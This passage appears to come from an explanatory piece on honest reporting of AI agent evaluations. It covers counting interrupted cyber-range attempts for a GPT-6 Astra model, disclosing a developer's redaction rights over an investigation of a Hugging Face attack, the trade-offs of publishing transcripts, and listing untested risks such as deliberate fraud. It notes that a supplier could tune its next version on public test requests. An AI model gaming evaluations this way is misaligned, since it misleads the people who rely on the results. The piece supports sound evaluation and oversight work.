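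EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports, for example, that GPT-6 Astra, the model before GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 11 attempts on the cyber range before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. Its success rate is 100 per cent if the interrupted attempt doesn't count and 92 per cent if it counts as a failure. Leaving it out is fair as long as the rule for interrupted attempts doesn't depend on how well the model was doing at the time.

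Readers also need to know who could change the report. OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the account of the Hugging Face attack, so the investigators, Wijk and colleagues, state at the front that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They also disclose that they took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They say they worried that a report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

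Publishing the transcripts would let readers check the scoring. NIST's draft lists this as an emerging practice, and researchers at Princeton University want it to be a condition of any serious claim about an agent's safety. But the shop's transcripts contain customers' addresses, and a supplier could tune its next version on any request that becomes public. The shop could publish a few dozen transcripts with the personal details removed and let an outside assessor read the rest in private.

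Untested risks are the easiest item to leave out, because there are no results to remind anyone of them. The assessors can copy every entry that no test covered from the list of risks they made at the start. The shop's report should say right next to the pass that deliberate fraud was not tested, since the head of customer service may read no further before she lets the agent pay refunds on its own.
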